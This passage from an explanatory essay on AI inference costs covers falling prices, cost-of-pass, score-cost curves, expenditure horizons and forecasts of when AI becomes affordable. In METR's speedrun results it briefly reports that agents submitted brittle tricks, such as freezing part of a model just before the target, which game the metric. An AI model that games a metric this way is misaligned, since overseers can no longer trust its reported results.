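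They start with open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers attribute any faster fall in the full sample to growing competition among the makers of closed models. On GPQA Diamond, that factor is 5.3 ÷ 4.6, or 1.15. Next, they allow for cheaper hardware by assuming that the cost of the same computing falls 30% per year, a factor of 1.43. They call the rest algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and more efficient model designs:

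5.3 = 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

On the mathematics benchmark, the algorithmic factor is almost the same, at 3.3, but the competition factor is 2.5. It could be that large because margins on mathematically strong models collapsed or because closed models improved faster at mathematics than open ones, and the method can't distinguish these explanations.

The hardware factor may be slightly too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts it at about 1.3 per year, which would raise the algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The choice of models matters more. With all open-weight models included, the 1.2-fold fall in price is smaller than the hardware improvement alone, which would imply no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues respond that many developers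 are optimizing for speed or for other abilities, so a model that is poor value on one benchmark isn't evidence that progress has stopped.

Some of the saving also comes from higher spending on training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it to imitate a large model's answers (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute roughly tenfold. User prices could therefore fall more slowly if developers stopped increasing their training budgets, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

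### The cost of a correct answer

Running a benchmark costs the same whether the answers are right or wrong. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that takes failures into account:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt succeeds

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is $8. A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $4, so it is cheaper per success even though each attempt costs more. Irregular's cost per success applies the same idea to a batch of completed runs.

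The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognizing a correct answer costs nothing. If checking each attempt costs $1, the two figures become $12 and $5.33, and the reliable model's advantage grows. Erol and colleagues note that users can add such costs to the formula, but omit them from their main results.

On multiple-choice tests, a model can achieve a low cost-of-pass by guessing. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond. Its cost-of-pass was about a fiftieth of a cent, far below that of any model that tried to solve the problems. But the guesses are useless in practice to a buyer who can't already recognize the right answer.

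A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass. To keep the measure finite, Erol and colleagues include human experts:

frontier cost-of-pass = the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert

They calculate this for each problem and average the results. They estimate that an expert costs $58 for a GPQA Diamond question, which takes about 35 minutes at $100 per hour, and up to $20 for an AIME problem. They tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, with eight attempts at each problem.

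The frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. These rates amount to 25-fold and 3.2-fold falls per year, but they apply only to the part of the cost above a floor estimated in the same fit. If a problem costs $10 and the floor is $2, one halving cuts the $8 above the floor to $4, for a total of $6. On school arithmetic and general knowledge, the cost dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off. On 16 customer-service tasks, where a human costs $2.06, the cost fell from $1.22 to $0.73 in about eight months.

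The cost on AIME fell mostly because models solved more problems, not because computing became cheaper. With GPT-4o and a human expert available, the average cost was $14.01 per problem. With o3-mini instead of GPT-4o, it was $2.03. An attempt by either model cost only 1 or 2 cents, so both averages consist almost entirely of the expert's fees, for 21 of the 30 problems with GPT-4o and three with o3-mini. When Erol and colleagues replaced American tutoring rates with Indian ones, the o3-mini average fell to $0.49 with the same model.

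This makes the frontier measure useful for forecasting what a mixed team of people and AI would cost. It is a poor measure of how quickly inference gets cheaper, and its halving times aren't directly comparable with Roodman's figure of 13-fold per year.

The results also suggest that better models lower costs more reliably than extra attempts do. Having a model answer three or four times and taking the majority answer didn't reduce the frontier cost-of-pass on any of the six benchmarks.

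### What can distort the trend?

A forecast that follows the price of a fixed score can start only once a model has reached that score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, at 30 cents per question. In 2023, when GPT-4 scored about 33%, no model could reach 75% at any price, so there was no price trend to extrapolate.

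The first price is also often unusually high, because developers setting a record have little reason to economize. In an extreme case, the o3 preview's record score on ARC-AGI-1 cost thousands of dollars per task. A trend line that starts from such a run falls steeply at first, partly because the run was wasteful.

Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. One might expect the reverse, since small models can reach the low scores. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have made greater use of distillation and other efficient designs. Another likely reason is that models had reached the low scores long before, so most of the easy savings had already happened. This explanation fits the finding by Erol and colleagues that costs on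 simple tasks dropped early and then leveled off. The rate for a newly reached score may therefore not hold in later years, and the average rate may not apply to every score.

Developers may also tune small models to well-known public tests. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so a small model that matches GPT-4's score may not be as useful as GPT-4. Zhu removed six of the tests that anchor the capability scale because models might have seen them in training. This barely changed the ranking of models, but in two versions of the analysis it lowered the estimated annual fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51, which is about as much as the headline rate of 0.51.

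Random variation in scores adds a smaller bias. Cottier and colleagues compared 33 GPQA Diamond scores from two testers and found that scores for the same model differed by 2.9 points on average. If ten cheap models all have a true score just below the threshold, one of them will probably pass by luck, and the method will select it because it is cheap.

Finally, a model's list price can change even when the cost of running it doesn't. A company can sell below cost to win customers, or raise its margin when demand is strong. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token price indexes fell sharply in the months before October 2026, which raised doubts about demand for AI. A price drop caused by weak demand could reverse, but gains in model efficiency would remain. Gundlach and colleagues excluded free promotional offers and also some price increases, which they attribute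 mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. Excluding those increases makes sense for measuring technical progress, though a customer who still depended on an old model would have paid the higher price.

### Why do record scores keep getting more expensive?

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold. The first estimate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The two trends are compatible, as this invented example shows.

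| Score | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **$1** | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 75% | not yet possible | **$5** | $0.50 |
| 85% | not yet possible | not yet possible | **$25** |

*Invented data. Bold marks the cost of each year's record score.*

In each row, the cost falls tenfold per year. The record score costs five times as much each year because it is a different and harder score. In 2026, reaching 75% costs 50 times as much as reaching 60%, and a tenfold saving makes up for only part of that:

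growth in the cost of a record = extra cost of the higher score ÷ yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score = 50 ÷ 10 = 5

*Razavi-Bench* shows how steeply cost can rise with the score at a single date. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for the full set of 150 answers, and about 95% costs $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, costs another $20.

Gundlach and colleagues also used their data to estimate progress at a fixed cost. Among best-value models, holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond but lowered it by only 15% on the mathematics benchmark and 19% on SWE-Bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more with mathematics and software, where it can raise scores without directly raising the cost of inference. Adding cost to the equation made no difference for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond,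 but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of release date, because their costs mostly rose over time.

Forecasting when a new ability will be cheap therefore requires a separate forecast of when a model will first achieve it and at what cost. If the first success costs $10,000 instead of $100, reaching any given lower price takes another 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 2.9 years if they fall 5-fold.

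## Can a forecast follow the whole score–cost curve?

A forecast can follow the whole curve within the range of budgets and dates that testers have measured. The forecaster models the best available score as a function that rises with both spending and time, and can then estimate the score at any budget in that range. Outside the range, the forecast quickly becomes unreliable, especially if the forecaster extends spending and time together.

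The surface gives the best score available at each combination of spending per task and release date. Holding spending fixed across release dates gives a fixed-cost trend. Holding the score fixed gives a fixed-performance trend, in which the required spending declines over time as prices fall. Successive benchmark records usually reflect both higher spending and better models.

### Other ways to summarize a curve

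In its July 2026 note, METR lists many ways to reduce a score–cost curve to one number. Some need only the agent's curve, s_A(x), which gives its score for spending x. Others compare it with a human curve, s_H(x). The table applies them to an invented agent that speeds up a program. People achieve a 1% speed-up for every $2,500, while the agent starts faster but levels off at 1.5%:

s_A(x) = 1.5% × (1 − e^(−x/$1,000))

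| Measure | Formula | Result for the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s_A(x) | 0.95% for $1,000 |
| Spending at a fixed score | s_A⁻¹(s) | $1,100 for 1% |
| Returns to spending | gain from doubling x | 0.35 points, from $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | maximum of s_A(x) − x/v | 0.90%, if each 1% is worth v = $5,000 |
| Human-equivalent spending | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) | $2,370 of human work for $1,000 |
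| Largest saving | maximum of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $1,430 |
| Human-relative cost at a fixed score | s_H⁻¹(s) ÷ s_A⁻¹(s) | 2.3 at 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $3,650 |

*Invented data. The notation s⁻¹ means the spending needed to reach a given score.*

METR describes two common patterns in the returns to spending:

score = a + b × ln x

ln score = a + e × ln x

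Each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points in the first formula and raises the score by the same percentage in the second, where e is the elasticity. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range of budgets. If one doubling raises a score from 10 to 12, the first formula predicts 14 after the next doubling and the second predicts 14.4. After ten doublings in total, the predictions are 30 and 62.

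The expenditure-adjusted score subtracts the cost of the work from its value. METR defines it with a utility function U(s, x), which is a buyer's rating of each combination of score and cost:

U(adjusted score, 0) = maximum over x of U(s_A(x), x)

The adjusted score is therefore the speed-up that, if it were free, the buyer would value as much as using the agent at its best budget. In the example, the best budget is about $2,000. It buys a 1.3% speed-up and costs the equivalent of 0.4 points, so the adjusted score is 0.9%. If a 1% speed-up were worth only $1,000, the best budget would be about $400 and the adjusted score would be 0.1%. Forecasting the adjusted score thus requires estimating what the work will be worth.

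Human-relative cost is the reciprocal of Redwood Research's cost ratio, measured at one chosen score. For the invented agent, it is 3.1 at a 0.5% speed-up and 1.3 at 1.4%. At 1.6% it has no useful value, because the agent can't reach that speed-up on any budget.

### When is one slice enough?

If a model's curve is flat, its score at any reasonable budget is enough. One number is also enough to compare two models if the newer one does everything the older one did for a constant fraction of the price:

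s_new(x) = s_old(k × x)

The price of every score falls by the same factor, k. With k = 10, a score that cost $100 with the old model costs $10 with the new one. On a logarithmic spending axis, the curve moves left without changing shape. Measuring the price drop at one score therefore gives k, which is enough to derive the whole new curve from the old one.

No value of k works if the new model reaches scores that the old one couldn't reach at any budget. Suppose the old model levels off at 40% and the new one at 70%. The cost of scoring 30% may have fallen fivefold, but the old model could never score 60%, so there is no earlier cost to compare for that score.

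McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' reach improved more consistently than their efficiency. That alone doesn't rule out a simple leftward shift of the curve, since a model that needs fewer tokens will also solve more tasks before it hits a cap. Their FrontierMath curves are stronger evidence against a simple shift. The two oldest models levelled off first, whereas a simple shift would have made the newer models level off earlier than the older ones and at the same score. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. A useful description of progress therefore needs at least two numbers per model, one for how far the curve has moved left and one for the height of its plateau.

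### The expenditure horizon

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which its score–cost curve crosses the human one. METR's estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun, which range from $0 to $3,300, therefore depend on how it measured both curves.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the contest's 82 records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 then estimated the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. METR multiplied those estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' memories, which gave 16 hours, or about $2,500, per 1%. This rate stayed surprisingly steady as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

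The records could have taken much more human work than METR counted. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average.

METR started the agents from record 78, which trains the model in about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs (the chips used for training) and five days to spend its $10,000 budget. In most runs, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost, and METR thinks its setup used the GPUs inefficiently. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because the human cost figure covers labour but not computing. The omission is small, since each contributor spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records.

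Cheaper experiments would barely have changed Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon, which METR estimated at $3,300. Its 1.5% improvement would have cost $3,750 in human labour, so the horizon would have been only $3,750 even if running the agent had cost nothing. When an agent's curve levels off early, the expenditure horizon mostly measures the height of the plateau.

Some of the agents' apparent progress was luck. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and an agent that keeps its best result so far tends to keep lucky ones. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If none of them affected training time and random error had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the luckiest would still look about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

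Not all the verified gains were useful either. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

The horizon is very sensitive to the human rate, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
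|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

*Expenditure horizons from METR.*

Raising the assumed human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon about 27-fold. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the $10,000 METR allowed per run, so it apparently relies on extending the agent's curve. A trend in expenditure horizons is meaningful only if the human rate stays fixed, and even then I would trust the order of the models more than the dollar amounts.

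### Why a second run adds so little

If an agent beats a person on a $3,000 budget, a buyer might expect to get twice the gain by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low. If people and agents find apples at rates r_H and r_A per dollar, and the spending on each is x_H and x_A, then

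share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and a person can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does.

| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
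| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $6,000 | 30% | 45% |

*Invented data, with r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1 per $1,000.*

The agent is ahead at $3,000, but another $3,000 adds only about one percentage point because few low apples remain. The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400. A buyer should stop using the agent much sooner, when the next dollar would achieve as much if spent on a person:

agent spending at the switch = (1 ÷ r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)r_H)]

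In this example, that is $1,350. The expenditure horizon therefore shows how much can be spent before an agent loses its overall lead, but it overstates how much a buyer should spend on the agent.

In this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress that soon ends, and people then continue at their old proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of the jump in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the possibility that AI helps human researchers work faster.

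The model also shows why expenditure horizons are difficult to compare over time. If testers start each new agent from the latest record, earlier agents will already have made some of the easy improvements, so the new agent's horizon will be too short. Record 78 already included some AI-made improvements. Starting from an old record can make the horizon too long, because newer models may have learned the later solutions in training. METR saw this when it started Opus 4.7 from record 12 (November 2024) and the agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

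### When agents win at every budget

The expenditure horizon becomes infinite once an agent matches or beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. It also grows very unevenly before that point. In the example above, the horizon would be about $9,200 for an agent that could reach 60% of the apples, about $23,000 for one that could reach 90%, and infinite for one that could reach them all. A forecaster who fitted a steady doubling time to the earlier values would miss the jump to infinity. METR adds that the horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, since a small error in either can move the crossing a long way.

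After that point, METR suggests describing agents as one would describe people, for example by the cost of each 1% improvement. Human-relative cost at a fixed score still works, because it measures the horizontal distance between the curves and doesn't need them to cross.

The same approach works for people who use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up counts only human time, so a comparison of total cost would also have to include spending on AI.

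### Fitting a surface

To fit a surface, a forecaster first measures a score–cost curve for each model, then takes the highest curve at every budget:

S(x, t) = the highest score for spending x among all models released by date t

This is the upper envelope, and different models can form different parts of it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives an example from 153 runs on another version of the contest, in which agents try to reduce the number of training steps. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had reached 3,100 steps and Opus 4.8 had reached 3,180. By the end of their best runs, which both lasted about three days, Opus 4.8 was ahead with 3,018 steps to Sol Pro's 3,058, so anyone using the 24-hour results to choose a model for a longer project would have chosen the wrong one.

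The envelope is biased upwards because it selects the luckiest results along with the best models. A forecaster can reduce this bias by choosing the leading model with one set of runs and measuring its score with another.

The next step is to choose a formula. Gundlach and colleagues' equation for the cost of running a benchmark already describes a simple surface. At a given score, it lowers the cost by the same factor every year, so it assumes that newer models only shift the curve left. To let newer models gain more from spending, the forecaster has to add a term that multiplies date and spending. For the invented models A and B in the first section, this formula reproduces the horizons at $10 and $100 exactly:

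log₂ H = 2t + 0.585u + 1.0 × t × u

H is the time horizon in hours, t is the number of years since model A's release, and u is the number of tenfold steps above $10. At $1, the formula gives horizons of 40 and 80 minutes for the two models, but the true horizons are 30 and 60 minutes. The formula is wrong there because it leaves out the bend in both models' curves at small budgets.

The last term, t × u, causes the most trouble in a forecast. The table shows what happens if its coefficient is really 0.5 instead of 1.0.

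| Forecast | Coefficient 1.0 | Coefficient 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, $100 (inside the data) | 12 hours | 8.5 hours | 1.4 |
| 3 years, $100 | 768 hours | 272 hours | 2.8 |
| 1 year, $10,000 | 108 hours | 38 hours | 2.8 |
| 3 years, $10,000 | 111,000 hours | 4,900 hours | 23 |

*Invented data.*

Extending either axis alone raises the error from 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold, while extending both raises it to 23-fold because the interaction term multiplies the two distances. The larger forecast, more than 50 years of human work for $10,000, also assumes that more spending always helps. A safer formula would include a plateau for each generation of models, but estimating the plateau requires runs with budgets large enough to reach it.

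When the score is a time horizon, the scale adds uncertainty. METR modeled difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, and got horizon estimates that performed better on held-out data. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by fitting the surface to success rates on individual tasks and calculating horizons afterwards.

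A surface can look more certain than it is, because a curve with 50 plotted budgets may come from a single set of runs. The forecaster should estimate uncertainty by leaving out or resampling whole models and tasks, rather than individual points on the curves. Models can differ a lot. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, with a spread of 11.0 points either way.

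The rate of progress may also change over time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate is right, a surface fitted to the earlier period with a constant yearly rate would already be too low.

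### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

Large budgets are expensive to test, so a forecaster would like to predict their results from small ones. This is easiest when the extra money pays for separate attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A task with a 2% success rate per attempt has an 87% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. However, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, and the tester then can't distinguish the task from an impossible one.

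For a whole benchmark, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a formula that often fits well:

ln(pass@k) ≈ a × kᵇ

Here pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and a and b are negative. If pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 40%, the formula predicts 74% for 1,000 attempts. If pass@10 is really 36% or 44%, the formula predicts 66% or 81% instead, so a 4-point error in pass@10 roughly doubles in the prediction.

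METR's July note cites a study by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which the share of solved tasks kept rising with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. But someone still has to identify the correct answer, and common methods for doing this without automatic checking stopped improving after several hundred attempts. The curve's shape also depends partly on how difficulty varies across the benchmark, so a curve fitted to one benchmark may not fit another.

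Long single runs are harder to predict. If a task needs 20 million tokens, a model capped at 5 million will fail it however often the tester repeats the run. This fits Jorgensen and colleagues' finding that short runs could rank models but couldn't reliably show which new tasks a model would solve.

The slope at the end of a short run can support a modest extrapolation. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling of the budget:

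slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If the score rose from 40% to 41.5% over that doubling, the slope is about 5 points per tenfold increase, and spending ten times the doubled budget would give about 46.5% if the slope held. The tester should check whether it holds on a few expensive runs before applying it to every model. Those runs should include the newest model, since older ones may level off sooner.

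### Will cheap models catch up?

The choice of scale can decide whether a forecast shows cheap models catching up with the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares developers whose training budgets grow exponentially with developers whose budgets stay fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the computing power effectively available to each also grows exponentially, but at different rates. If performance P depends on effective compute C, the gap after t years is

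gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀), with b > a > 1

If P has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both sides approach the same limit. If P has no limit, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, the gap disappears only if P grows more slowly than ln(ln C), which itself grows extremely slowly. When P equals ln(ln C), the gap settles at a constant, ln(ln b ÷ ln a). When P grows faster, for example as ln C, the gap widens forever.

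The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizons. Both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the frontier developer triples its investment every year. The table gives values calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Cheap model's horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Cheap model's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
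| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

For the same models, the gap in horizons keeps growing, while the gap in success rates rises to 33 points after four years and falls to about 7 after eight. The paper presents these as stylized estimates. They use METR's old seven-month doubling time, so the dates are probably too late.

The argument also applies to two users of equally capable models whose token budgets per task grow at different rates. The gap in their success rates eventually closes. But if reliability is measured in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, the formula for repeated attempts implies that the lead of the user with the larger budget keeps growing. This scale suits work where each failure does serious damage, since going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine failures in ten.

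A measure without an upper limit can still level off in practice. The paper cites Ord's analysis as evidence that time horizons show sharply diminishing returns to inference spending. If so, a larger token budget would not give a lasting lead. AISI's results suggest that newer models level off later, so the lead could last longer than Ord's data imply. The paper does not settle what happens to the lead when training and inference budgets grow together, because calculating it would require a formula for their joint effect.

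## How does a trend become a date when spending has limits?

Extending a trend line gives the date when an AI will first be able to do a task, if spending keeps growing as it did before. Using AI for that task may not cost less than paying a person until years later, and it may take longer still to become cheap enough for wide use. To predict these later dates, a forecaster has to estimate how much the first success will cost and how fast that cost will fall.

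### Three dates for one capability

The first date is when an AI can complete the task at any price. The second is when the AI costs no more than a person would charge. The third is when the price is low enough for wide use, usually well below what a person would charge, because buyers also have to check the work and change how they operate.

In an example from Epoch AI, the first AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a developer would charge $5,000, AI matches that price one year after it can first do the job. If most potential users would pay only $500, AI reaches their price a year later.

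The general formula follows from steady exponential decline. If the price falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

price = first price ÷ gᵗ

Let R be the first price divided by the acceptable price. The price becomes acceptable when gᵗ = R, so

delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

If the first success costs 30 times the spending limit and the price falls tenfold a year, success comes within the limit about 1.5 years later. If the price falls only threefold a year, it takes about 3.1 years.

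| First price ÷ acceptable price | Price falls 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 30 | 6.4 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 300 | 10.7 years | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |

*Calculated from the formula.*

Published estimates of g range from Zhu's 1.7 to above Roodman's 13, so the rate of decline is usually a larger source of error than the first price. Tripling the first price delays the date by about six months if prices fall tenfold a year, and by one year if they fall threefold.

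The formula also assumes that the decline continues. Epoch AI thinks it may slow, because models below a certain size are probably too small to be good general agents, however developers train them. Suppose the job in the example can never cost less than $400, and only the part of the price above $400 falls tenfold a year. The price then takes 2.7 years instead of two to reach $500, and a buyer who would pay at most $300 never gets the service.

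If R is below 1, there is no delay between the first date and the second. This seems usual for the software tasks in METR's suite, where Redwood Research found that successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would charge. The delay matters more for records that depend on unusually expensive runs, such as the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1.

### Which date matters for risk, and which for jobs?

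The first date matters most for risk from a well-funded actor. An intelligence agency that wants to break into one important network can pay far more than the usual wage for the work. It may also value secrecy or speed, or be unable to hire enough experts. A forecast based on affordable use would give defenders a date that is too late.

Employment depends mainly on the second and third dates. An employer has little reason to replace a $5,000 job with a $50,000 AI run. The price that matters includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results.

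In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord applies this to the first AI systems with roughly human-level general ability. Earlier trends suggested that such systems would cost much less than human labour, so their owners could deploy them at once and spend the profits on renting chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using a system up to tenfold. Human-level AI may therefore cost more than the equivalent human work at first.

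High running costs also limit how many copies can work at once. This affects risk as well as jobs, since an actor who can afford one expensive attack may not be able to afford a thousand. The first date is therefore right for a threat that needs a single success, but it can be too early for a threat that depends on scale.

### Why can't spending keep growing?

Spending on a task is limited by what the task is worth. When a person could do the same work, the limit is usually what that person would charge. Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes this point in a reply to Ord. He distinguishes the one-time gain of letting an AI's cost rise toward the human cost from gains that developers can repeat without spending closer to that limit.

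The time left before an AI costs as much as a person has the same form as the affordability delay:

years left = ln(1 ÷ cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the cost ratio)

A cost ratio of 3% can grow 33-fold before the AI costs as much as a person. That would take about five years if the ratio doubled every year, or 3.2 years if it tripled. After that, spending per task can keep growing in dollars, but only as fast as the tasks get larger.

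Tasks that no person can do have no human price, so the limit on spending for them is the value of the result. A company might spend millions on a useful drug design, but it wouldn't spend that much on each spreadsheet.

The supply of computing limits total spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to about $2.6 trillion a year, so a forecaster who assumes that growth needs to explain who would pay for it.

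Computing per task can also grow more slowly than total computing because people keep giving agents more tasks. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If the chips were already fully used and the number of agent tasks doubled, the average task could get at most 2.3 times as much inference. A developer can exceed that average for a few attempts at a record score, but not for a product with millions of users.

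### Removing spending from the trend

Since budgets can't grow at the same rate forever, a long forecast should separate their contribution from the rest of the trend. Rearranging the growth formula from the section on slopes gives

doublings a year at a fixed budget = observed doublings a year − e × budget doublings a year

where e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to spending. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles three times a year, budgets quadruple every year, and e is 0.4. Quadrupling is two doublings, so spending contributes 0.8 of the three doublings and the fixed-budget trend has 2.2. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings away.

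The date then depends on how budgets change. The last column of the table shows the effect if elasticity is 0.4 now but rises by 0.1 a year because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

| Budget per task from now on | Elasticity stays at 0.4 | Elasticity rises by 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Quadruples over one year, then stays the same | 2.8 years | 2.6 years |
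| Quadruples every year | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |

*Time until an imaginary agent reaches a 2,000-hour horizon.*

With constant elasticity, a one-time budget increase reduces the number of doublings still needed by a fixed amount. Quadrupling the budget contributes 0.8 of the seven doublings, and progress then returns to 2.2 doublings a year.

With rising elasticity, the larger budget keeps the slope steeper even after the budget stops growing. The horizon still doubles 2.4 times a year, because each new model gains more from that budget than the previous one did. The predicted date therefore depends on the budget at which the forecaster measures the fixed-budget trend, and a pace taken from an older, smaller budget would make the date too late. The first row is the same in both columns only because 2.2 is the pace at today's budget.

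Extrapolating a rising elasticity is risky because AISI's evidence for it comes from few models, and extra tokens may eventually stop improving scores. When the elasticity is unclear, it is safer to give a range of dates, with one end calculated for budgets that stop growing now and the other for budgets that keep growing at their recent rate until they reach a stated limit.

### Could unused room for spending speed progress up?

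The argument so far suggests that spending limits will make progress slower than the trend, but the low cost ratio in Redwood Research's reanalysis supports the opposite view. If horizons have been growing without any rise in cost relative to people, the trend has not depended on such a rise, and holding the ratio steady would not slow it. Companies could still raise spending from 3% of human cost towards 100%, and any gain would come on top of the existing trend.

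The size of that gain depends on the elasticity. Greenblatt's rough figure for tasks with easily checked answers implies an elasticity of one third. If the budget is a share of human cost, a longer horizon also brings a larger budget, so the total gain is

gain in horizon = (rise in cost ratio)^(e ÷ (1 − e))

With e = 1/3, a 33-fold rise in the cost ratio makes the horizon about 5.8 times as long, or 2.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, any given horizon arrives about ten months earlier.

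This estimate is generous. The agent would have no cost advantage left, and the budget for the longest task would be about 190 times as large, so the elasticity would have to hold over a very wide range. If checking and maintenance cost 30% of the human price, inference spending can rise only about 23-fold, but this barely changes the result. The date still comes about nine months earlier.

Ten months is a substantial gain, but it can happen only once. The argument is strongest for near-term forecasts of what a determined user could achieve. It matters less for employment, since an employer saves nothing by using an AI that costs as much as the worker.

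### A slowdown in training compute

Developers also need compute to train models and run research experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen to METR's trend if growth in that compute slowed. Its compute figures exclude inference, so the estimate covers how quickly developers can make better models, not how much users spend on each task.

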